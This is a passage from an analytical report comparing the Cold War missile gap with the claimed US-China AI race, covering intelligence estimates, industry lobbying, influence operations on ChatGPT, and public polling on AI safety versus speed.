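American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test centers, but not most of the places where the missiles might be. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly in response to Soviet protests, and they ended permanently when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the CIA recovered usable film from its secret photographic satellite, CORONA, on the fourteenth attempt. Bird and Bird report that this one mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the next year, the photographs showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, told them in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax.

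In September 1961 the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even this was too high. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose history Bird and Bird also reprint, say a later count put the mid-1961 total at four. The Arms Control Association counts two deployed missiles at the end of 1960, but the difference between two and four is trivial compared with forecasts in the hundreds.

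The table shows what the agencies expected for mid-1961 at each stage. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* is the source of the February 1960 figures. It began to give more weight to launchers, since a missile is useless without one.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for mid-1961 | Disagreement among the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles possible | None on the total |
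| August 1958 | Up to 500 missiles possible | None on the total |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Army and Navy about 140, Air Force 185 |
| August 1960 | No agreed figure | Army and Navy about 50, Air Force about 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Army and Navy "a few", Air Force at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Air Force about 50 |
| Later count | 4 launchers | |

Accounts of the missile gap don't always match these documents. Kaplan, for instance, places the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 in the February 1960 estimate, but their forecast was still near 140 then, and they didn't lower it until August.

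The Soviets had so few ICBMs because their first one, the SS-6, worked well as a rocket but was impractical as a weapon. Its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful and move ahead with a successor. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and kept adding more.

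Once analysts could see the launch sites, their estimates were fairly accurate. In September 1961 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 long-range missile launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. They also estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. America's allies therefore faced a real missile threat throughout the years when Americans wrongly believed they were behind in long-range missiles.

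### Why people believed in the gap

In the CIA's own explanation, written in 1968 and preserved in its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz attributes the error mainly to missing evidence. He concedes that the agencies "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, but thinks their estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it. He writes that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed them. The agencies also had little American experience with missiles to compare against, and they reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment.

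That was sensible in 1957, when the United States could see very little of the Soviet Union. It became less sensible as the search kept finding nothing and some of the clues pointed clearly the other way. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, didn't believe the count and told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was underreporting tests. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so either the Soviets had held many more tests or the forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960 was wrong. A search for undetected tests found none, and CIA officials slowly accepted that the forecast was wrong.

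In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviets had carried out only 25 tests, not the 30 to 40 it had expected. CIA analysts calculated that building a force of 500 missiles would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, but found no sign of such an effort. In 1960 the head of Army intelligence objected that his colleagues were dismissing negative evidence as insufficient, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

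Soviet deception made the uncertainty worse, which supports the realist explanation. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. He later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed about Soviet power. Naftali, who has worked with Soviet records, thinks Khrushchev bluffed because he was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. An American president who dismissed the claim and turned out to be wrong would have been in serious trouble.

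The disagreements followed budgets so closely that uncertainty doesn't explain them. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest or nearly the highest estimates of Soviet forces. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. High estimates could also help Convair win contracts and the Democrats win an election. But self-interest is a poor guide to who was right. The Army and Navy had as much reason to underestimate as the Air Force had to exaggerate, yet their estimates were more accurate. CIA analysts had no financial stake in missiles and still guessed far too high. Kaplan attributes this to a shared assumption that the Soviets were preparing to strike first. When the bombers failed to appear, analysts concluded that Moscow must be building missiles instead.

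In a 2008 article, Huw Dylan found that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had much of the same information as the Americans but took a calmer and more accurate view of the Soviet program.

By Cramer and Thrall's definition, the secret estimates look more like a bad mistake than threat inflation. The analysts marked which numbers were arbitrary, recorded dissents and revised their estimates as evidence came in, though too slowly. "Threat inflation" better describes the public campaign, in which people left out those labels and picked the highest figures.

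### Would a real gap have mattered?

In January 1959, Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, made the most sophisticated case for alarm in an article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He argued that deterrence depended on the force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, not on missile totals, and he thought America's bombers were too exposed to guarantee retaliation.

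The logic is sound, and the Air Force did start to disperse its bombers. But RAND's calculations depended on how many missiles the Soviets had. Its strategists tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, which seemed low. The Air Force was RAND's main source for these figures, so few people at RAND knew that other services expected about 50.

The CIA's *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'* (1959), by an unnamed officer, accepted as fact that the Soviets would soon have many ICBMs and the Americans few, but argued that no responsible planner in Moscow could advise an attack. To disarm the United States, hundreds of missiles would have to arrive almost simultaneously and with complete surprise. Between a quarter and a third of American bombers could be kept ready to take off within 15 minutes, and missiles can't hit a bomber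 in flight. Soviet air defenses would have to stop the bombers that escaped, while American submarines fired their own missiles. The officer thought the Soviet Union would suffer at least 100 megatons in return.

The officer expected Soviet missiles to free Moscow from a one-sided nuclear threat and make its foreign policy bolder. That is a real harm from losing a lead, but a much smaller one than national destruction. Roggeveen later raised similar doubts about how much second place mattered. The officer's assessment would have been different if the Soviets had a weapon that stopped all retaliation, which is what proponents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence to be.

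### Team B and the opposite error

In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let outside critics reassess the agency's evidence on the Soviet Union. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, which came to be called Team B. It accused the CIA of underestimating Moscow's drive for superiority and expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. According to the political scientist Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, they had 235. Team B also looked for a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound. Despite the Army's 1960 warning about negative evidence, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system, even though it had found none.

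Discounting every frightening estimate is a bad rule, as Wohlstetter showed in 1974. He compared the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet forces in the 1960s with what the Soviets went on to build, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. The Soviets had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963 and about 1,500 by late 1972, more than the United States had. In *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the CIA concedes that its analysts in the 1960s failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles.

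Wohlstetter's sample begins after the missile gap, so it leaves out the worst overestimates. It also can't show how far the Soviet buildup was a response to the American one, a possibility the security dilemma describes. The objection still stands, because analysts recently embarrassed by one error may overcorrect, and a rival that is far behind can catch up.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Both gaps mainly led to more spending. Nuclear weapons testing in Nevada is a better example of Cold War urgency overriding a safeguard.

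The United States had carried out its postwar nuclear tests on Pacific islands, which was slow and expensive. In December 1950, with the Korean War going badly, President Harry Truman approved a site in Nevada, and the first test followed within weeks. Fallout drifted over towns and farms, especially in southern Utah. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, assured residents that there was no danger. When the commission discussed complaints about fallout in February 1955, commissioner Thomas Murray insisted that nothing must interfere with the tests. The commission warned makers of photographic film about fallout in advance so that they could protect their products, but it did not warn dairy farmers, although radioactive iodine was collecting in milk.

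In 1984 a federal judge, Bruce Jenkins, found that the government had been negligent in monitoring the fallout and warning people about it. An appeals court overturned the ruling three years later because the law protects the government from being sued over such policy choices. In 1990 Congress apologized to the people who lived downwind and set up a compensation fund. Congress acknowledged that the government had exposed them to extra risk without their consent for the sake of national security.

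The rivalry behind the tests was real, as the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, and American scientists did need data. But telling families to stay indoors or throw away their milk would not have delayed work on the bomb. Officials feared that such warnings would turn the public against the tests. Moving the tests underground was a more demanding safeguard, and engineers had to learn how to do it. After a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the United States carried out most of its roughly one thousand tests underground.

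### Questions to ask about a claimed gap

These cases suggest five questions for anyone who hears that a rival is ahead or about to be.

1. **What is being counted?** Missiles, launchers and factory space gave very different pictures of Soviet strength. In AI, the count might be of top models, chips, patents or factories using robots.
2. **Who is counting?** It helps to know whether a second group has seen the same evidence and reached another number, as the Army and Navy did.
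3. **What do they gain?** The question applies equally to those who say that there is no gap.
4. **Is a worst case being offered as a forecast?** What a rival could do with every resource it has is different from what it will probably do, and neither should be compared with one's own official plans.
5. **What would disprove it?** If a failure to find the weapon only shows how well the enemy has hidden it, nothing could.

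Some AI claims do poorly on the fourth and fifth questions. "China could reach superintelligence first" is a statement about capacity, like the 500 missiles, and satellite photographs can't check it because the breakthrough hasn't happened. The people doing the counting often have something to sell, as Wang did. A rival's announcements are no more reliable than Khrushchev's were, though Chinese companies may have reasons to understate their progress as well as to exaggerate it.

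In other respects, AI is much easier to check than Soviet missiles were. Anyone can run the same tests on a Chinese open-weight model and an American one, whereas Americans in 1960 could not obtain an SS-6 and test it. Ordinary researchers can therefore measure much of the gap between released models without waiting for the government to declassify intelligence.

Public tests don't cover models that companies keep for their own use or systems that armies run in secret. They also don't show how much a lead is worth. A missile launcher was a fairly uniform object with a known purpose, but a higher score on a mathematics test might mean a great deal for a country's power or hardly anything. A claimed AI gap can therefore be wrong in a way that the missile gap was not, because the numbers may be accurate but still a poor guide to who could defeat whom.

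## Who built the claim of an AI race with China, and how did it spread?

The AI race narrative began with a plan that China published, whereas Soviet secrecy had helped Americans believe in a missile gap. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's goal to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI and cites its target of a $150 billion industry. The planners also admitted that China was behind, partly because it lacked high-end chips. According to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), some Americans took the announcement as the start of a new technological contest.

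*When the Chips are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, finds that the technology industry used the idea of a race with China to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, and that it overstated China's interest in AGI. Liu, a journalist, presents much of this account in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She compares what executives said about China with the policies they wanted, and follows money and staff between companies, think tanks and government. This evidence can show who made the claim and who gained from it, but not what officials would have decided without the claim.

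### A defense for Facebook and a pitch to the Pentagon

In 2017, before there was much public talk of an AGI race, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials about an "AGI Manhattan Project" that he said was already under way in China. To keep up, he argued, his company would need billions of dollars in government money, according to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

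In April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg, who had been trying to win over the Chinese government two years earlier, told them that American companies had to be free to innovate in areas such as facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. In the same answer, he accepted that companies should get special consent for such features. A press photographer captured his notes, which included an answer to use if a senator proposed splitting up the company: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

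The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, finds the same argument in fights over competition and privacy law. In 2021, when the House was considering bills to limit the power of the biggest platforms, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that the bills were a danger to national security. Twelve former security officials then made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to the industry. The next year, an executive of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could hold American companies back in a "global race with China".

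The Chinese government was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its competition law and writing data protection laws at the time, though these arguments often described China as a place without rules. In a July 2021 order, the Biden administration rejected the industry's reasoning and said that the right answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The House bills never became law, but it is hard to say how much the talk of China contributed, because technology companies had many other ways to fight them.

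Military suppliers wanted the government to buy more AI. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, said that either America would own AI or its adversaries would. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a defense contract worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy what both companies sold, so the contracts don't prove that the warnings worked.

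### A commission gives the claim official standing

Until 2021 the race was mostly something executives and a few officials talked about. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, then made it the basis of a national program. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many other members also came from industry. Its final report warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer links between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

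After the commission closed that October, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had run its staff, started the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with much the same goals. They modeled it on a 1950s Rockefeller study project, directed by Henry Kissinger, that called for higher military spending a few months after Sputnik. The AI Now Institute sees this move from a public commission to a private successor as evidence that a "sporadic talking point" had become an institution.

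A commission is useful to someone trying to frame an issue as a security threat because it separates the claim from the person who profits from it. A senator who would discount a warning from a Google executive can cite a report that Congress ordered. But the commission's members had also seen a good deal of evidence, and because AI expertise was concentrated in the industry, a panel without insiders might have had trouble judging what the technology could do.

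### AGI raises the stakes

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Liu draws on reporting by *Wired* to trace the policy to a small group of officials. Several had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, or at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also served on Schmidt's commission and researched threats to human survival at Oxford.

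Chinese leadership in AI would be bad for America in many ordinary ways. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some in Washington began to fear something much worse, because they came to accept the dominance doctrine and to think AGI might be only years away. In January 2025, Axios reporters who had spoken privately with senior Biden officials wrote that the officials calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues).

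Two essays from 2024 brought this thinking to a wide audience. In "Situational Awareness", published in June, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so and that the race he advocated was partly a prediction. He soon started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers, and by the time of Liu's article it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

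Dario Amodei's essay that October, "Machines of Loving Grace", is mostly about the good that AI could do. In its section on geopolitics, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and deny its rivals chips. The coalition would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined and confront those that refused with a superior military. Amodei credited the idea of an entente to an unpublished draft from RAND.

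Neither essay argues against safety rules. People who worried about AI escaping human control wrote much of the AGI version of the race claim, and many of them wanted both a lead over China and more safeguards. The Internet Governance Project (2026) considers this incoherent, because fear of dangerous AI is a reason to slow down and cooperate with other countries, and racing means speeding up to beat them. But it is possible to hold both views by supporting export controls to slow China and using the resulting lead to work on safety. Amodei and others took this position, but they couldn't stop people with other aims from borrowing their warnings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already argued, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance.

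### DeepSeek and the turn to diffusion

On January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models of the time. Within days, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). Sputnik was also a real achievement, but Americans learned less from it about Soviet weapons than they thought.

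Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that same day. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said DeepSeek showed that Trump had been right to revoke it, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. But Trump had promised to revoke the order during his campaign, long before DeepSeek released R1, so Sacks was using DeepSeek to justify a decision Trump had already made.

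Democrats also adopted the language. Abiri cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman, who testified that day, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". According to Lawfare, Cruz had said when he announced the hearing that the way to win was to out-innovate China, not to burden developers with European-style rules. The leader of a technology trade group also cited the race to defend the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

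The Trump administration still described AI as a race, but its goal became the worldwide adoption of American technology. Some of its officials didn't believe AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The July 2025 AI Action Plan opens with a race for "global dominance" and recommends that officials remove regulatory barriers, speed up construction and discourage state rules. The goal of worldwide adoption suited Nvidia, which called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

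The idea of what the winner gains may be changing again. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) describes a speech to the United Nations on September 22, 2026, in which Trump renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control". Three days later he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two were due to continue their governments' talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November. The race narrative has therefore lasted through three different ideas of what the winner gets, and through negotiations with the supposed opponent.

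### Jobs, advertisements and campaign money

The two administrations hired from very different networks, though both networks already believed in some version of the race. RAND and CSET, which supplied ideas and staff to the Biden White House, both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy also supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and agencies. Trump's advisers came mostly from venture capital and technology companies. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and Amazon, among others.

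These moves help explain how an idea in an essay can become policy within a year or two. They don't show that anyone acted in bad faith, since governments need people who understand AI. Large companies and executives also gave $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund, but each gift was less than 0.5% of the fund's $239 million.

Companies also took the message to the public, most bluntly in Wang's newspaper advertisement. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 warning that America was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". A year earlier, a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for had made the same point against a California safety bill. Zuckerberg was still making a version of his 2018 argument in August 2026, when he called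 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

The largest sums go to elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The committee could describe almost any safeguard that way, because it doesn't have to show how much delay the safeguard would cause. Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one of them for California.

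Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The moratorium's failure in Congress showed that this is an exaggeration, but it explains why a lobbyist would invoke China.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on what the Action Plan should contain, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each replied in March. All three cited competition with China or American leadership, and wanted more electricity for data centers and more use of AI in government. OpenAI and Google also agreed on state laws and copyright, but Anthropic had different priorities. The three disagreed about chip exports.

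| Issue | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Federal preemption | Federal preemption | Not among its main requests |
| Copyright in training data | Freedom to train on protected works | Freedom to train on protected works | Not among its main requests |
| Chip exports | Controls combined with promotion of American AI abroad | Lighter burdens on American cloud providers | Tighter controls |

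OpenAI relied on the China argument the most. Liu counts more than 30 mentions of China in its submission, at least one in every policy proposal. The company argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever data they liked, so if American developers couldn't do the same, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". It also proposed giving companies relief from state rules in return for working voluntarily with the federal government.

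Google focused more on how regulation could hold back innovation and less on the Communist Party. It sells computing power worldwide, and it objected that Biden's last round of export rules put too much of the burden on cloud companies like itself.

Anthropic's submission gave the most urgent timeline, as the company expected extremely capable systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic used that forecast to ask for some new safeguards. It argued that the government should be able to test models for national security risks and should help AI companies protect their models from theft. It also asked for stricter limits on chips for China.

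Each company's requests fit its business quite well. OpenAI was facing copyright suits, Google had a large cloud business, and Anthropic sold no chips and stood to benefit if Chinese competitors couldn't get them. The three lists would look more alike if the race determined which policies were needed. Only Anthropic asked for more government scrutiny of models like its own, although a company that already tests its models carefully may gain if rivals have to do the same.

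### Belief, profit or strategy?

Liu acknowledges that some who promote the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The private interviews with Biden officials support this, because the officials said much the same thing in them as in public. People who merely found the claim useful would have had less reason to repeat it in private. Sincerity is still only weak evidence that a claim is accurate, since the CIA's analysts sincerely expected 500 Soviet missiles and were wrong.

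Commercial interest best explains why companies used the race argument against regulation. They used it against privacy law in 2018, competition law in 2021 and state AI laws in 2025, which had nothing in common except that technology companies disliked them. Zuckerberg's prepared answer about a breakup is unusually direct evidence that a company had planned the argument. But commercial interest poorly explains the October 2022 chip controls, which cost Nvidia, AMD and Intel sales in a large market. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links those controls to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who had singled out advanced computing as strategically important in a speech that fall. Officials had their own strategy, and much of the chip industry opposed it.

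Chinese leaders also gave Americans reasons to worry. In October 2018 Xi told senior officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for global dominance a "fiction" from the start. That goes too far if he means Beijing didn't see itself as competing, since the 2017 plan explicitly refers to international competition. His case is stronger on AGI. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national goal and that the real race to build it is among American companies. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin takes a middle position, accepting that the competition and the risks are real but doubting that the United States is in a decisive race for AGI.

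These explanations are compatible. Beijing's plan explains why the alarm started in 2017, officials' strategy explains the export controls, and the belief in AGI explains why people began to speak of survival. Without commercial interest, the United States would probably still have a policy of competing with China in AI, but it would be much less clear why that policy should include weaker rules on privacy or copyright.

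*When the Chips are Down* also comes from writers with interests of their own, which Liu partly discloses. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it also funds the center where Liu is a resident journalist. Ó hÉigeartaigh studies the risks of advanced AI at Cambridge. They might welcome the conclusion that fears of China are exaggerated, because those fears get in the way of safety rules. However, the article names Open Philanthropy among the organizations that spread the AGI version of the race, and notes that it once gave OpenAI $30 million. This part of the account is more credible because it implicates a funder of the writers' own work.

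### Older fears of Asian technology

Some critics trace the narrative's appeal to a longer history of American fear of Asia. In the 1980s, that fear centered on competition from Japanese carmakers. In 1982, near Detroit, two white men with ties to the car industry beat Vincent Chin to death. According to a witness, one of them had blamed people like Chin for lost jobs. Chin was Chinese American, not Japanese. The media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins later used the term "techno-orientalism" for Western images of the Japanese as technically brilliant but cold and machine-like.

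Critics see something similar in the common claim that Chinese people don't mind giving up their privacy, which supposedly gives Chinese companies endless data. The AI Now Institute says this claim is only loosely supported and points to China's growing regulation of personal data. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, one of the claim's best-known proponents, said only that Chinese users "tend to be more willing" to trade some privacy for convenience or security.

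The suspicion has also harmed individuals. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program to catch spies and stop the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors charged university researchers, many of Chinese descent, often for failing to disclose ties to China rather than for spying. Several cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The department ended the program in 2022 after concluding that it had created a perception of bias.

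Racial fear may help explain why some audiences readily accept the claim, which is the kind of explanation constructivists look for. It can't be the whole reason, since Americans exaggerated Soviet missiles at least as badly. China also differs from the Japan of the 1980s, which was a military ally under American nuclear protection. A person can worry about the Chinese government's weapons without holding any view about Chinese people, but the history is a good reason to check whether a claim is about a government's conduct or an ethnic group's supposed character.

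### Fake accounts and real electricity bills

By 2026, some supporters of the AI industry were using the race to attack their opponents personally, as well as the rules those opponents proposed. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centers. Sanders later invited two Chinese experts on AI governance to join a discussion at the Capitol. Kelly, of the American Edge Project, responded that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated push against data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

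OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published on June 10, 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned and that probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and hid their location. Users in the group OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips blaming data centers for high electricity bills. They posted the results on X next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese company whose clients included provincial governments.

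The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments about American trade policy, with instructions to show Trump but never Xi. OpenAI linked the group to X accounts that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI thinks the operators were probably serving the Chinese government's interests but couldn't identify the institution behind them.

Hardly anyone noticed either campaign. OpenAI put them in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an operation spreads, because they stayed on one platform and most of the posts got little or no response. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told CyberScoop that this looked like a foreign operation "jumping onto the bandwagon of a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate". OpenAI had an interest in the subject, because it needs data centers and was a target. But it also reported that the campaigns had failed,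 which a company that only wanted to discredit its critics could have left out.

OpenAI still considered the campaigns important because they showed which messages Chinese operators were testing. It compared them with fake accounts that in 2022 had attacked Western companies in rare-earth mining, another industry that Beijing considers strategic. The comparison somewhat supports the view that Chinese operators target foreign competitors in such industries. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reports that independent researchers found the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin.

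A much bigger claim, that China was paying local activists to oppose data centers, was already circulating among investors. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that it had spread widely in Silicon Valley despite a lack of evidence. OpenAI's report contains nothing about payments to activists. Shortly before the report came out, Republican lawmakers had asked the administration to investigate foreign influence campaigns against American AI, and Gizmodo expected many of them to welcome the report.

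Michael Rosen (2026) went further in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He accused Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of giving Beijing "unwitting assistance" and wrote that the report made Sanders's efforts look "even more reprehensible". But he acknowledged that the Chinese campaign had had little effect and that some objections to data centers were legitimate. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was more careful. He accused Beijing of trying to divide Americans but said that they deserved answers about data centers, according to Madhyamam.

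Rosen's criticism of Sanders doesn't follow from OpenAI's evidence. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had introduced their bill before the report appeared, and neither OpenAI nor Rosen showed that the fake accounts had influenced them. Opposition to data centers was also far too widespread for a few unread posts to have caused it. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* cites a poll in which more than half of Americans supported a moratorium on building them. The accounts in the "Tech and Tariffs" group attacked Trump's tariffs, and arguing that every American who dislikes tariffs is helping Beijing would be just as weak. Whether data centers raise household bills depends on electricity prices and on who pays for new power plants, regardless of who drew the comic strip.

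## Do the public and experts accept the race argument?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and many think China is already ahead. But when pollsters ask them to choose between faster development and safety rules, large majorities choose the rules. A securitizing move succeeds only if its audience accepts it. On this evidence, the public accepts that the two countries are competing in AI but not that the competition calls for weaker safeguards.

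Most Americans want both AI safety rules and a US lead in AI, according to a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, the group Eric Schmidt helped start after his AI commission closed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Yet 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views. The result is more believable because the Special Competitive Studies Project campaigns for American leadership in AI and had little reason to hope for this answer.

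A year later, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It found that 77% considered it at least somewhat important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, almost the same as Gallup's figure. Support looks much weaker if only the top two answers are counted, since 43% called it extremely or very important and 34% called it somewhat important. Groups differed more in enthusiasm than in basic agreement. Among Republicans, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats. The share was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

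Pew also found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and 18% thought they were about equal, while a third weren't sure. Many Americans are therefore readier than Trump, who says the United States is leading, to accept the premise that the rival is close. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 87% of Americans thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely.

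RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly agrees with the White House that the country is in a race for dominance. That seems right, but people can believe there is a race and still want to keep every existing rule.

### When pollsters make people choose

Someone answering Gallup's question could choose slower development and assume that America would stay ahead anyway. The polling firm Change Research told voters that stricter regulation might cede the lead to China. A majority of the 2,702 registered voters it surveyed from April 3 to 7, 2026, still preferred stricter regulation, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it on those terms. Swartz gives neither percentages nor the exact question, so it is hard to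 say how firm the majority is.

This is still the most direct test of the race argument, because the question includes the possibility that a safeguard could change who wins. Voters who choose the safeguard anyway must think that it is worth the loss, or that coming second would be tolerable. But the question was about losing a lead, and voters might answer differently if it were about losing the country's independence.

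Most other polls offer an easier choice. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in March 2025, 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". A Fox News poll by Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, and few people like to choose against the public interest.

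| Poll | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025, US voters | Strict rules even if innovation slows, or fewer rules for innovation and competitiveness | 62% to 20% |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules |
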